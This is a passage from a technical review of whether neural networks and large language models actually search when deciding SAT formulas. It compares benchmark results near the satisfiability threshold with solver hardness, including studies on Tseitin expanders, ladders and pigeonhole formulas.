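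Mojžíšek and colleagues offer another explanation, that these networks gradually reduce the number of violated clauses by adjusting continuous values. They compare this to semidefinite programming, which replaces each true-or-false variable with a vector of length one. A reference vector stands for "true", and the method moves the other vectors so that as many clauses as possible hold. It then rounds each variable to true or false according to whether its vector points towards the reference.

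Their own networks behave much like this. The vectors start at random and separate into two groups, while the number of violated clauses falls quickly at first and then slowly. On unsatisfiable formulas from 40-variable pairs, where at least one clause must be violated, one network reached a single violated clause 96 per cent of the time. Unlike standard semidefinite programming, though, the networks can get stuck, and different random starts lead to different results.

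These observations don't distinguish their account from Shoham and colleagues', because WalkSAT's count of violated clauses also falls quickly and then slowly, and WalkSAT also depends on its starting point.

### Does the network fail where its algorithm fails?

Each proposed algorithm fails at a different density, so the density at which a network fails can help choose between them. WalkSAT's threshold depends heavily on the version. Kramer and colleagues cite a proof that the plain version, which never chooses greedily, takes linear time below α = 1.63, and experiments in which it stops working at about 2.6. The greedier version used by Achlioptas and colleagues worked up to about 4.2. The NeuroSAT that Skenderi and colleagues trained stops working at 3.8, so it is neither of these versions.

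NeuroSAT's advantage over plain WalkSAT at densities above 2.6 probably comes from how it chooses its flips rather than from a good starting assignment. Kramer and colleagues trained a graph network to suggest likely values for the variables. When local search used the suggestions only to choose its starting point, it needed fewer steps but solved no more formulas. When it also used them to choose each flip, it solved 14 per cent more on average. Support could guide NeuroSAT's choice of flips.

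But how well a network encodes support doesn't determine where it fails. Shoham and colleagues also trained two simpler versions of NeuroSAT, one by the original method and the other to imitate NeuroSAT's vectors. All three networks encode support equally well in dense formulas, but they solve different shares of those formulas.

| Network | Single-support clauses encoded correctly | Solved at α = 3.8 | Solved at α = 4.0 | Solved at α = 4.25 |
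|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroSAT | 89% | 100% | 67% | 43% |
| Simpler update rule | 89% | 96% | 70% | 26% |
| Simplest version | 89% | 75% | 45% | 16% |

Shoham and colleagues describe the three versions as equally accurate, but these figures from their appendix contradict that. An account based on support alone does not explain why the simplest version fails earlier.

The two studies trained their networks differently, so the textbook algorithm should not be compared with the threshold of 3.8. Skenderi and colleagues trained theirs on random formulas to reduce clause violations and increased the number of rounds with formula size. Shoham and colleagues trained theirs on satisfiability labels and always ran it for 500 rounds. Their network solved every random formula up to α = 3.8 and 67 per cent at 4.0. These results look similar, but they are averages over four formula sizes, so they cannot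 show where the curves for different sizes cross.

A fair test would run one set of trained weights and the textbook algorithm on the same formulas at several sizes, with more steps for larger formulas. Before the test, the textbook algorithm would need a definite rule for its first 30 rounds. If only one of them keeps solving large formulas at α = 4.1, the interpretation is missing something important.

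Agreement on 3-SAT would not be enough to confirm the interpretation, because unrelated methods can fail at the same density. QuerySAT and simulated annealing both stop working at a density of 4.1 on 3-SAT, but on 4-SAT QuerySAT stops at 9.1 and simulated annealing at 9.5. NeuroSAT's weights accept clauses of any length, so the same network could also be compared with the textbook algorithm on 4-SAT, which was not used to derive the interpretation.

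## Language models near the satisfiability threshold

Researchers can test a graph network outside its training region because they chose that region. They usually don't know what a large language model was trained on. Its data may include textbooks on DPLL, solver code and formulas of every density, so researchers can't rely on changing the density α to separate training formulas from test formulas.

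The model is very unlikely to have memorized the answers, because a freshly drawn formula is almost certainly new. Ten variables allow 960 different three-literal clauses, and there are roughly 10^75 ways to choose 43 of them. But the model may have learned a shortcut, such as answering "unsatisfiable" when a formula is long. Researchers therefore plot accuracy against the ratio of clauses to variables and compare the curve with the work a solver needs. This comparison is weak evidence, because accuracy could dip near the crossover from mostly satisfiable to mostly unsatisfiable formulas whether the model is guessing or doing a search that runs out of steps. More informative tests check whether the model's proposed assignments satisfy the formula, whether it still finds satisfying assignments when they are rare, and whether it can distinguish two nearly identical formulas when only one is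 satisfiable.

### Formulas with up to ten variables

*Can Large Language Models Reason?* (Hazra, Venturato and colleagues, 2024) drew its test set from a pool of 60,000 random 3-SAT formulas with 3 to 10 variables, two thirds of them satisfiable. The models received each formula either as lists of integers or as a menu puzzle, in which each variable is a food and each clause is a person who likes some foods and dislikes others. The model has to choose what to order so that everyone gets at least one wish, or return two empty lists if this is impossible. GPT-4 Turbo correctly answered about 10 per cent of the formulas given as integers in the hard region around the threshold. The paper concluded that language models are incapable of true reasoning.

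A year later, Hazra and colleagues repeated the test with newer models and about 5,000 formulas. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 also fell to about 10 per cent accuracy on menu puzzles in the hard region. DeepSeek R1, trained with reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought, did better in the hard region than the other four did in the easy ones. It was also nearly perfect on 2-SAT and Horn formulas, with no dip at the 2-SAT threshold.

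A model can score 10 per cent without any search. At this density, setting each variable to match its more frequent sign leaves about 6 per cent of clauses unsatisfied. If clauses fail independently, that assignment satisfies all 43 clauses of a ten-variable formula about 7 per cent of the time, and all 30 clauses of a seven-variable formula about 16 per cent of the time.

A model can also produce the easy-hard-easy curve without searching. At low density, even a random assignment has a fair chance of working, and at high density "unsatisfiable" is almost always right. A model that offers a plausible assignment for short formulas and answers "unsatisfiable" for long ones would do badly only in between. Hazra and colleagues suspect that the weaker models use length as a cue, and they found some answers calling a formula unsatisfiable merely because it was complex.

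They attribute the dip itself to the inherent hardness of the formulas. *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard*, discussed in the next section, tests that link on formulas with similar sizes and densities.

### What R1's success shows

The other models did worse when satisfying assignments were rare, but R1's accuracy hardly changed, which is evidence that R1 was not simply guessing. If a fraction r of all assignments satisfy the formula, the probability that at least one of k independent random guesses satisfies it is 1 − (1 − r)^k. The table gives this probability for a ten-variable formula, along with the result of checking every assignment.

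| Share of assignments that work | One try | 20 tries | All 1,024 assignments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 88% | 100% |
| 1% | 1% | 18% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 2% | 100% |

A flat curve therefore suggests that R1 covers most of the possible assignments, either by checking them or by ruling out many at once, but it can't show which.

R1 could often have checked every assignment within its token limit. It could write up to 32,000 tokens before answering, and the formulas in the pool had 7.2 variables on average. Seven variables have 128 assignments, which leaves 250 tokens to check each one. Ten variables have 1,024 assignments, which leaves only about 31 tokens for each, probably too few to write out the checks. But a few guesses with unit propagation settle most formulas of that size.

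R1's written reasoning looks more like DPLL than enumeration. Hazra and colleagues annotated some of its chains of thought by hand and found that it picked frequent variables, derived forced values, and backtracked to an earlier choice after a conflict. GPT-4o assigned values greedily and never backtracked.

R1's search also contained errors a solver would not make. On one satisfiable formula with ten variables, it wrote that a clause forced a variable to be true when the clause was already satisfied. It also relied on a value it had undone, and it concluded that the formula was unsatisfiable without exploring the whole search tree. Elsewhere it checked only 47 of 48 clauses. Its search was less orderly on menu puzzles than on raw formulas, which suggests that the method depends partly on a familiar format.

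In the hard region, R1 was better at identifying satisfiable formulas than at producing satisfying assignments for them. A completed search that finds a formula satisfiable also produces an assignment, so some of R1's correct verdicts probably came from a faulty search or from a guess after an unfinished one. The length of its output doesn't track solver effort either, since it grows with density and stays high well above the threshold, where a solver does less work. Hazra and colleagues explain that R1 tries several strategies before it answers that a formula is unsatisfiable, though longer formulas also take more text to work through.

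Hazra and colleagues' results support the claim that R1 carries out an error-prone search on formulas small enough for almost any systematic method to work. This claim is narrower than their conclusion that R1 shows signs of having learned the underlying reasoning. Showing that R1's method scales would require testing it on formulas with too many assignments to list.

### One answer at every density

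In a 2026 study, Zhang and colleagues gave 12 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek larger random 3-SAT formulas, with 75 variables each. They used 320 formulas at each of five densities from α = 3.5 to 5.5. Most models answered "satisfiable" nearly every time, so their accuracy tracked the share of satisfiable formulas, falling from close to 100 per cent at α = 3.5 to close to zero from α = 5.0 upwards.

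The prompt may have contributed to this. It called for a step-by-step method but limited the output to the verdict, a witness if there was one, and the numbers of branches and conflicts, so a model that doesn't reason before answering would have had little room to write out a search. The models' reported branch counts did not peak near the threshold as a solver's do. But these counts are weak evidence about any actual search, because the models generated them as text and nobody measured them.

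GPT-5 was the only model whose share of "satisfiable" answers fell steadily as density rose, although it fell later and more gradually than the true share. o1 was the next best, but it was biased towards answering "unsatisfiable". GPT-5's curve could come from a search that often fails, or from a rough heuristic that formulas with more clauses are less likely to be satisfiable.

Other studies have also found a bias towards "satisfiable":

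- In *SATBench* (2025), which turns SAT formulas into word puzzles, o4-mini scored 78.0 per cent on the hard puzzles but only 65.0 on the unsatisfiable ones. If half of the hard puzzles were satisfiable, it got about 91 per cent of those right.
- In *The Tell-Tale Trace* (2026), Llama3-70B called 80 per cent of unsatisfiable formulas satisfiable at its hardest levels.

We would not expect this bias toward answering "satisfiable" from a genuine search that runs out of steps. Neither a local search that finds no satisfying assignment nor an unfinished DPLL search provides grounds for that answer. A model that calls an unsatisfiable formula satisfiable has either given an assignment that fails or given none. Checking any assignment it gives against the clauses would catch the mistake.

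### Scoring pairs instead of formulas

Zhang and colleagues scored models on minimal pairs of formulas so that a model would gain nothing by always giving the same answer. The Accurate Differentiation Rate (ADR) is the share of pairs in which the model labels both formulas correctly.

Let s be the share of satisfiable formulas that the model gets right and u the share of unsatisfiable ones. Each pair has one of each, so accuracy is A = (s + u)/2. A pair counts only if both answers are right, so ADR can't exceed the smaller of s and u, and the smaller of two numbers can't exceed their average. For the lower bound, at most a share (1 − s) + (1 − u) of the pairs contain a mistake, so at least s + u − 1 contain none. Together these give

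2A − 1 ≤ ADR ≤ A,

and ADR is never below zero. The table compares the two scores for some simple patterns of answers.

| Pattern of answers | Accuracy | ADR |
|---|---|---|
| Always "satisfiable" | 50% | 0 |
| "Satisfiable" nine times in ten, at random | 50% | 0.09 |
| A fair coin for each formula | 50% | 0.25 |
| Every satisfiable formula right, 60% of unsatisfiable ones right | 80% | 0.60 |

A biased guesser can therefore have an ADR below 0.25. Models without a reasoning stage typically had an ADR below 0.2 on problems with 25 or more variables, and their accuracy was about 50 per cent. This may be the same bias towards "satisfiable" that appeared at 75 variables, though Zhang and colleagues describe it as a collapse of reasoning.

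GPT-5 scored 0.79 at 25 variables, so its accuracy was between 79 and 89.5 per cent. This is better evidence of search than R1's results at ten variables. A formula with 25 variables has 33.5 million assignments, too many to write out, and the two formulas in a pair have nearly the same statistics. GPT-5 must have ruled out many assignments at once, although it could have done so with fairly little backtracking.

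At 50 variables GPT-5's ADR was 0.35, but only about 20 per cent of its runs finished. If unfinished runs had counted as wrong, the ADR could not have exceeded 0.20, so the score must cover only pairs in which both runs finished. GPT-5 therefore got both answers right in at most about 7 per cent of all pairs. If this test used 70 pairs, as the others did, no more than 14 were complete. The standard error is then about 13 percentage points, so 0.35 is not clearly better than the 0.25 expected from random guessing. GPT-5 usually ran out of time at 50 variables, so these results are weak evidence of how well it would reason with more time.

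Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-5 on pairs of graph-coloring problems translated into SAT. At the size they label N = 30, its accuracy was 77 per cent and its ADR was 0.60. They read the gap as a sign that accuracy overstates reasoning. But GPT-5's precision and recall imply that it solved about 76 per cent of one kind of problem and 79 per cent of the other correctly. If errors on the two members of a pair were independent, the expected ADR would be 0.76 × 0.79 = 0.60, which matches the observed score. ADR is stricter than accuracy, so a gap between them doesn't by itself show that the model used a shortcut.

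### Easier problems and other forms

On 2-SAT, GPT-5 kept a high ADR up to 50 variables, the largest size in that experiment. DeepSeek's reasoning model dipped at 25 variables, while Claude Opus 4 failed on nearly all pairs with more than 10 variables. So 50 variables alone are not too many for GPT-5. The contrast with 3-SAT may be due to the extra search or to the longer formulas. Near the 2-SAT threshold, a 50-variable formula has about 50 clauses and 100 literals. A 3-SAT formula with 50 variables and α = 4.0 has 200 clauses and 600 literals.

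Zhang and colleagues also turned their 3-SAT pairs into vertex-cover problems, which ask whether a limited number of points can touch every line in a graph. GPT-5's ADR at 25 variables dropped from 0.79 to about 0.27. Length complicates this result too, because the new problems are much longer as well as different in form. The textbook conversion turns a formula with 25 variables and 100 clauses into a graph with 350 points and 625 lines.

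Across all models, the verdicts on a formula and its graph agreed 75.3 per cent of the time. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a sign of stable decision rules. A bias towards answering "yes" could produce similar agreement, because a model that answered "yes" at random 86 per cent of the time would give matching answers about 76 per cent of the time.

### Formulas that need no search

If long searches were the only obstacle, language models should do well on 2-SAT formulas, which can be solved without them. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving 2-SAT formulas of controlled structure to seven open models with 14 to 120 billion parameters.

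One family consists of unsatisfiable formulas built around a loop of implications. The smallest version with three variables is

(¬a ∨ b) ∧ (¬b ∨ ¬a) ∧ (a ∨ c) ∧ (¬c ∨ a).

If a is true, b must be true, which makes a false. If a is false, c must be true, which makes a true. Longer versions insert more variables into the two chains. Three other families are always satisfiable:

- **Tied variables.** Some variables are free, and each of the others must equal one free variable or its negation.
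- **Forced variables.** Pairs of clauses fix some variables, and the remaining clauses contain literals of only one sign.
- **Bridge.** One group of clauses has only positive literals, another has only negated ones, and a single clause connects them.

The table shows results for the two strongest models. Each figure covers ten formulas in six wordings. For satisfiable formulas, the second number is the share of answers with a valid witness.

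| Family | Clauses | Qwen3-Next-80B: verdict / witness | GPT-OSS-120B: verdict / witness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implication loop | 5 | 100% / – | 92% / – |
| Implication loop | 100 | 77% / – | 40% / – |
| Tied variables | 10 | 100% / 92% | 100% / 83% |
| Tied variables | 50 | 98% / 8% | 100% / 8% |
| Forced variables | 100 | 98% / 73% | 100% / 83% |
| Bridge | 100 | 92% / 23% | 100% / 53% |

With only ten formulas per setting, small differences mean little, but the gap between correct verdicts and valid witnesses (satisfying assignments) is very large. Verdicts are also weak evidence when every formula in a family is satisfiable, because a model that always answers "satisfiable" scores 100 per cent. Llama-3.3-70B gave the right verdict on 93 per cent of the 50-clause formulas with tied variables but produced no valid witnesses, and it called 88.3 per cent of the unsatisfiable formulas satisfiable.

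Finding a witness for tied variables takes no backtracking. The model can choose any values for the free variables and copy or negate them for the rest. A 50-clause formula has 25 tied variables, so if each value is right with probability q, all of them are right with probability q^25. A success rate of 8 per cent corresponds to q of about 0.91. The same calculation for Qwen3-Next gives 0.98 with 10 clauses and 0.96 with 20. Errors therefore compound, and they also seem to become more common as formulas grow.

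Formula length explains only part of the difficulty. Adding irrelevant clauses on new variables made all three satisfiable families harder, but a formula with 50 clauses of tied variables could be harder than one with 20 such clauses and 30 irrelevant ones. Es-sebbani and colleagues report that the models often failed to merge equivalent variables and kept rechecking the same constraints.

Shuffling the clauses changed scores in every family. It raised scores with tied variables, perhaps because it broke up misleading groups of neighboring clauses, and lowered them with forced variables. When a formula contained the same 50 clauses twice under different names, the models rarely detected the repetition and did about as badly as on 100 different clauses. Fixed sentence templates all gave similar results, but accuracy fell by about 25 percentage points when another language model rewrote the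 clauses as short stories.

For loops with 75 clauses, two chains of similar length were harder than one long chain and one short one. The opposite would be expected if the longest chain were the main obstacle. Models may find the short chain, from a to ¬a for example, and declare a contradiction without following the other. The short chain only proves that a is false, but the answer still counts as correct because every formula in this family is unsatisfiable. A possible control, which the published benchmark does not include, is to remove one clause from the long chain. The formula would then be satisfiable, and the same shortcut would give the wrong answer.

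### Newer models, with and without a solver

None of the scores above comes from the strongest models at the end of 2026. According to Gamarnik, the internal OpenAI model that proved the satisfiability conjecture also solved some 370 other problems. Proving theorems is a different task from deciding a 50-variable formula step by step, but these results are a reason not to treat GPT-5's scores as the limit of current models.

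*MathConstraint* (Pati, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models in May 2026. Its 329 problems cover 39 types, including graph coloring, placing queens on a chessboard and constructing Latin squares, and none are random 3-SAT formulas. Each problem asks for a solution or a statement that no solution exists. The models answered once without tools and once with a Python environment that included SAT solvers.

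| Model | Verdict right, no tools | Fully correct, no tools | Fully correct, with code and solvers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 79.0% | 66.9% | 80.9% |
| Grok 4.20 | 67.8% | 58.1% | 66.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.2% | 51.7% | 72.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56.8% | 42.6% | 77.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.0% | 18.5% | 70.5% |

Since 69.3 per cent of the problems have a solution, always answering "satisfiable" would get more verdicts right than three of these models do. It would earn no credit for a solution, so the fully correct column is a better measure of what the models can do.

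Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran without extended thinking, was strongly biased towards answering "satisfiable" and got only 16.8 per cent of the unsatisfiable problems right. Based on the published scores, it correctly labelled about 220 of the 228 satisfiable problems but gave a valid solution to only about 44. The scores are also lower because Pati and colleagues kept only problems that at least one leading model had failed.

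Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and four other models on SAT and eight kinds of puzzle. Accuracy dropped abruptly as problems grew, which they took as evidence of brittle heuristics because they assumed that real algorithmic reasoning would degrade gradually. But the accuracy of enumeration with a step limit drops just as abruptly, so an abrupt drop is not evidence of a shortcut.

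Access to a solver changes what a test measures. Hazra and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo translate menu puzzles into formulas and passed them to MiniSat, which raised accuracy to about 100 per cent at every density. GPT-4 Turbo only had to copy each person's preferences into a clause. In *MathConstraint*, the models had to work out how to express each problem for a solver, and even GPT-5.5 failed on about a fifth of the problems. Results also depend on how often a model may run code. When Pati and colleagues rescored the recorded runs with a limit of four rounds instead of eight, some models' scores fell by up to 37 percentage points.

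## Whether solver hardness measures difficulty for a network

Comparing a network's accuracy with a solver's work makes sense only if formulas that are hard for the solver are also hard for a network that actually solves them. But solver hardness is the number of conflicts or guesses that occur when one family of programs works on a formula. A network might use a different method, for which different formulas are hard, or no solving method at all.

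Random formulas can't test this assumption because three things happen together as they approach the crossover. Solver work rises, satisfying assignments become rare, and density stops predicting the answer. The dip that Hazra and colleagues found there and the curves that Zhang and colleagues measured therefore can't show that solver work was the cause. A proper test needs formulas that have the same density and answer but take a solver very different amounts of work, and research on proof length provides them.

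### Resolution and proof length

Resolution is a proof system with a single rule. From the clauses C ∨ x and D ∨ ¬x it derives C ∨ D, because C must hold if x is false and D must hold if x is true. A formula is unsatisfiable exactly when repeated use of this rule leads to the empty clause, which has no literals and so can't be true. Take the unsatisfiable 2-SAT formula from earlier sections:

(b ∨ c) ∧ (b ∨ ¬c) ∧ (¬b ∨ d) ∧ (¬b ∨ ¬d).

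1. b ∨ c and b ∨ ¬c give b.
2. ¬b ∨ d and ¬b ∨ ¬d give ¬b.
3. b and ¬b give the empty clause.

The length of a proof is the number of clauses in it, including the ones it uses from the formula, so this proof has length 7.

Every run of a clause-learning solver that ends in "unsatisfiable" can be turned into a resolution proof, as Chew, de Colnet and colleagues (2024) explain in *Hardness of Random Reordered Encodings of Parity for Resolution and CDCL*. So if even the shortest proof is exponentially long, the run will be too, whatever guesses the solver makes. When a short proof exists, a solver that made the right choices could follow it, but a real solver may miss it. Conflict counts are therefore only a rough guide to the length of the shortest proof.

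### Expanders, ladders and pigeons

A Tseitin formula is a set of parity constraints on a graph. Each edge is a variable, and each vertex has a charge of 0 or 1. The variables on a vertex's edges must sum to its charge modulo 2. The four-equation parity system in the section on test formulas is a small example in which the graph has four vertices and an edge between every pair.

Adding up all the constraints counts each edge twice, so on a connected graph the formula is satisfiable exactly when the sum of the charges is even. Anyone who recognizes the structure can decide whether it is satisfiable by adding the charges. Resolution has no rule for addition, so it has to express each partial sum in clauses, and a parity constraint on w variables takes 2^(w−1) clauses.

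The size of the partial sums depends on the graph. Adding the constraints for a group of vertices cancels the edges inside the group and leaves those that cross its boundary. On a ladder (two rails joined by rungs), a proof can add the constraints in order from one end, so that at most three edges cross the boundary at any time, and a sum over three edges takes four clauses to write. An expander is a sparse graph in which every group of up to half the vertices has a number of outgoing edges proportional to its size, so the boundary becomes wide at some point whatever order the proof follows. A sum over ten edges takes 512 clauses, and one over twenty takes more than half a million.

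This sketch covers only proofs that add constraints one by one, but Alasdair Urquhart proved in 1987 that every resolution proof for these expander formulas is exponentially long. The general measure is treewidth, which describes how far a graph is from being a tree. A tree has treewidth 1 and a ladder has treewidth 2. De Colnet and Mengel (*Characterizing Tseitin-formulas with short regular resolution refutations*, 2021) proved that, for graphs with a fixed limit on edges per vertex, short regular resolution proofs exist exactly when treewidth grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of vertices. In regular resolution, no path through the proof eliminates the same variable twice.

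Even the order of the variables can affect how hard a formula is to refute. Chew and colleagues studied formulas stating that the sum of n variables is both even and odd. Each half is a chain of small parity constraints that takes the variables in some order. A short proof exists if both chains use the same order, but if one order is random, the shortest resolution proof is almost always exponentially long. Earlier experiments had found solvers timing out at around n = 50. A stronger proof system can refute the same formulas in about n log n steps, so the difficulty comes partly from the method.

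Pigeonhole formulas are a second hard family. They state that n + 1 pigeons fit into n holes with no two sharing a hole, using one variable for each pigeon-hole pair. With three holes there are 12 variables and 22 clauses. Counting the pigeons and holes shows that the formulas are unsatisfiable, but Armin Haken proved in 1985 that resolution needs exponentially many clauses to refute them.

### Nearly the same density, different work

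Lucky Verma used these families to test language models in *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard* (July 2026). The main comparison is between Tseitin formulas on random graphs with three edges per vertex, which are very likely to be expanders, and Tseitin formulas on ladders. All the formulas are unsatisfiable, and no clause has more than three literals. The expander formulas have a density of 2.67, and the ladder formulas have a slightly lower density. The table shows how much work the clause-learning solver Glucose needs to solve them.

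| Variables (expander) | 12 | 18 | 24 | 36 | 48 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median conflicts, expander | 28.5 | 68.5 | 113 | 550 | 2,551 | 5,550 |
| Median conflicts, ladder | 8 | 20 | 33 | 59 | 84 | 117 |
| Ratio of mean conflicts | 3.3 | 3.5 | 3.6 | 10.2 | 28.5 | 51.4 |

Five other solvers agreed that expanders are harder from 36 variables upwards, though at about 60 variables their ratios ranged from 32 to 227.

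Verma then gave 243 formulas to each of three models: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3. The set contained 60 formulas from each of four families, plus three pigeonhole formulas. The models received the clauses as lists of integers and had to say whether each formula was satisfiable, but didn't have to give a satisfying assignment.

| Family | Correct answer | Llama 3.3 | Llama 4 | Mistral 3 |
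|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tseitin, expander | unsatisfiable | 18% | 53% | 30% |
| Tseitin, ladder | unsatisfiable | 38% | 22% | 47% |
| Random, α ≈ 6 | unsatisfiable | 27% | 0% | 2% |
| Pigeonhole (3 formulas) | unsatisfiable | 100% | 33% | 100% |
| Random, α ≈ 3 | satisfiable | 92% | 100% | 38% |

If formulas that are harder for solvers were also harder for networks, every model would do better on ladders. Llama 3.3 and Mistral 3 did, by 20 and 17 points, but Llama 4 did 32 points worse. The pooled gap is only 1.7 points in favor of ladders (p = 0.74) because sizeable gaps in opposite directions nearly cancel. The kind of graph did seem to affect individual models, but not consistently. With 60 formulas per family, the standard error of a gap is about 9 points, so Mistral 3's gap could be due to chance. Mistral 3 also gave no verdict on 29 per cent of all formulas, and these counted as errors.

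Across all the unsatisfiable formulas, the models were right slightly more often when Glucose needed more conflicts (a correlation of +0.15). The random formulas probably account for much of this, since Glucose needed the least work to solve them and two of the models got almost none of them right.

The main limitation of the accuracy results is that they cover only 12 to 30 variables. The 51-fold difference appears at about 60 variables, where nobody measured the models' accuracy. At 12 to 24 variables, the difference is about 3.5-fold, and a method that is allowed 120 conflicts would solve most formulas of both kinds.

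The two families also match least closely at small sizes. The smallest expander formula has 12 variables and 32 clauses, while the matching ladder formula has 10 variables and 24 clauses, 8 of which have only two literals. A model could respond to any of these differences without being affected by proof length.

### Relabeling the variables

Llama 3.3 got all three pigeonhole formulas right, although they belong to a family with exponentially long proofs. To find out why, Verma made 15 versions of each pigeonhole formula with three to seven holes by renaming the variables and shuffling the clauses and literals. None of this changes the answer or the length of the shortest proof.

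Llama 3.3 was right on all five formulas in their standard layout but on only 5 of the 75 rearranged versions, a drop of 93 points. Llama 4 was right on none of the standard versions and 5 of the rearranged ones. Llama 3.3 was not doing a search on the standard layout, since the names would hardly affect a search.

Textbooks and solver benchmarks often include pigeonhole formulas, so Llama 3.3 may have recognized the layout and recalled the answer. If so, it should also misclassify satisfiable formulas that resemble them. It classified 9 of 48 such lookalikes as unsatisfiable, compared with 1 of 48 random formulas with the same number of variables and density. This difference is in the expected direction but far smaller than the effect of relabeling, so recognition is plausible but not established.

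### Output length and solver work

A model might get harder formulas wrong and still spend more effort on them, so Verma also compared output lengths. Llama 3.3 produced a median of 555 tokens on expander formulas and 557 on ladders. Llama 4 produced fewer on expanders (1,223) than on ladders (1,387), and Mistral 3 showed no clear difference.

The reasoning model Nemotron 3 Ultra is a better candidate for real search. With a limit of about 16,000 tokens, it used a median of 8,385 tokens on expanders and 9,998 on ladders. With twice the limit and larger formulas, expanders had the higher median, at 19,976 tokens compared with 17,889 for ladders, but that difference could easily be chance. These medians exclude runs that reached the limit or gave no verdict, and leaving out the longest runs could hide a real difference.

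Nemotron used the most tokens on the unsatisfiable formulas that were easiest for Glucose. On random formulas at α ≈ 6, all 28 runs that gave a verdict reached the 16,000-token limit, and only one was correct. Glucose refutes such formulas after about ten conflicts, but they have more than twice as many clauses as Tseitin formulas with the same number of variables. A solver can look up the clauses that contain a variable with almost no computation, whereas a language model has to find them in the text and often copies them out. The number of conflicts doesn't include most of this extra work.

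Even when output length follows an algorithm's work, the match may not extend to problems unlike those in training. Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, trained a transformer from scratch to write out the steps of A*, a standard path-finding algorithm, on 500,000 mazes from one generator. On new mazes from that generator, the model found a correct path 80 per cent of the time, and the length of its written search roughly followed that of A*. On one of the other kinds of maze, the two lengths were no longer related. On 100 grids with no walls, the model found a valid path in only 5, and on some it kept writing until it reached its limit of 32,000 tokens.

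### Evidence that structure matters

Jiang and Cai (2026) view proof length more favorably in their workshop paper *Beyond Clause Count*. They gave language models several families of Tseitin formulas with matched numbers of clauses, and found that some families were still substantially harder than others. They propose proof length as a way to understand these failures. But the families also differed in number of variables, input length and clause length, any of which could explain the differences in difficulty. They also found that overall accuracy often hid a strong bias towards one answer.

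The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Jiang and Cai found that counting clauses isn't enough to predict difficulty, and the opposite gaps for Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 support that. Verma tested the stronger claim that the family with longer proofs is harder.

Better evidence for that stronger claim comes from a task in which models can't succeed by guessing. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, asked models to write proofs that a program checked. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded on 72 per cent of the problems in the relevant task. The leading models did very well on problems that need only a chain of forward steps of the form "if these hold, so does that". They did much worse on Tseitin formulas and a variant of the pigeonhole problem, and none reached 40 per cent on subset-cardinality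 formulas, which spread a counting argument across many small constraints. Problem size does not explain this ranking, because some of the easier families had larger problems.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou suggest that language models, like resolution, are good at finding local contradictions and bad at combining many constraints. This fits the results, but they compared whole families of formulas and did not measure solver work on each problem. Small formulas from a family known to be hard can also be easy. For example, unit propagation alone refutes the subset-cardinality formula they use as an illustration.

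Leaving solver work aside, the way a problem's constraints connect helps predict whether a model will fail. In *CIRCE Divines LLM Task Complexity from Constraint Structure*, Hong, Xu and colleagues (2026) turned problems from seven benchmarks into graphs of variables and constraints, then predicted which problems each of four language models would answer correctly. Given one success and one failure, their method ranked the success higher 73 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for the best method without a graph. On SATBench, the word puzzles made from SAT formulas, it clearly helped for one model (77 per cent against 71) but not for a stronger one (60 against 62). Some of the gain may come from problem size, because the graph also shows how many variables and constraints a problem has.

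### Reconciling the results

The formulas' small size could be enough to explain the missing effect. Exponential growth can still produce only a small difference at 12 variables, and a threefold difference in solver conflicts may be too small to detect among a model's other errors. If so, accuracy on expanders and ladders should differ once formulas reach 36 variables or more, provided that the models still solve some of them.

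Answer bias is a more direct explanation of the scores. Every Tseitin formula in Verma's test is unsatisfiable, so accuracy on them is just how often the model answered "unsatisfiable". Llama 4 called almost every random formula satisfiable, whether it was or not. Its gap of −32 points therefore means that something about expander formulas made it answer "unsatisfiable" more often. Without satisfiable Tseitin formulas in the study, we can't tell whether it would have done the same on those.

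The low scores on easy formulas also make it doubtful that these models were searching. A search that could handle 40 conflicts would refute nearly all the random formulas and most of the ladders, but no model got even half of either family right. The assumption behind threshold tests is about networks that solve formulas, so models that don't solve them can't disprove it, but they show that a model's failures need not follow solver hardness.

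I think the lack of search is the most convincing of these explanations for the three models in the accuracy test. It fits Nemotron less well, because Nemotron writes thousands of tokens and may be searching in a way that conflict counts measure poorly.

### What this means for a network trained from scratch

An experimenter who controls the training data can separate these explanations. None of the experiments below appears in the studies above.

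If answer bias is the problem, each unsatisfiable Tseitin formula needs a satisfiable partner. Replacing one vertex's four clauses with the other four sign patterns on the same variables changes that vertex's charge and makes the formula satisfiable. The partners have the same graph and density, and equal numbers of positive and negative occurrences of every variable. A network with an answer bias but no method for deciding satisfiability would score 50 per cent on both expanders and ladders.

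Joining the two ends of the ladder into a ring would make the match exact. Every vertex then has three edges, as in the expander, so every clause has three literals and the two formulas have the same number of variables and clauses. The ring's treewidth is at most 4 at any length, so its proofs stay short.

If small size is the problem, the test has to use formulas with at least 36 variables. These are difficult for a transformer that writes out its search, because several hundred conflicts would fill its context. Graph networks can take larger formulas, but NeuroSAT cannot be used for this test. It starts every literal with the same vector, and every literal in these formulas occurs in exactly four clauses, so it makes the same prediction for the expander, the ring and both of their satisfiable partners.

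Starting from random vectors would break such ties, but greater expressive power alone would not always be enough. In *On the Expressive Power of GNNs for Boolean Satisfiability*, Peltonen and Wattenhofer (2026) consider the Weisfeiler-Leman tests, a hierarchy of procedures that label the parts of a graph by their surroundings and limit what most graph networks can distinguish. For every level of the hierarchy, they adapt a construction similar to Tseitin's to produce a satisfiable and an unsatisfiable 3-SAT formula that the test at that level can't tell apart.

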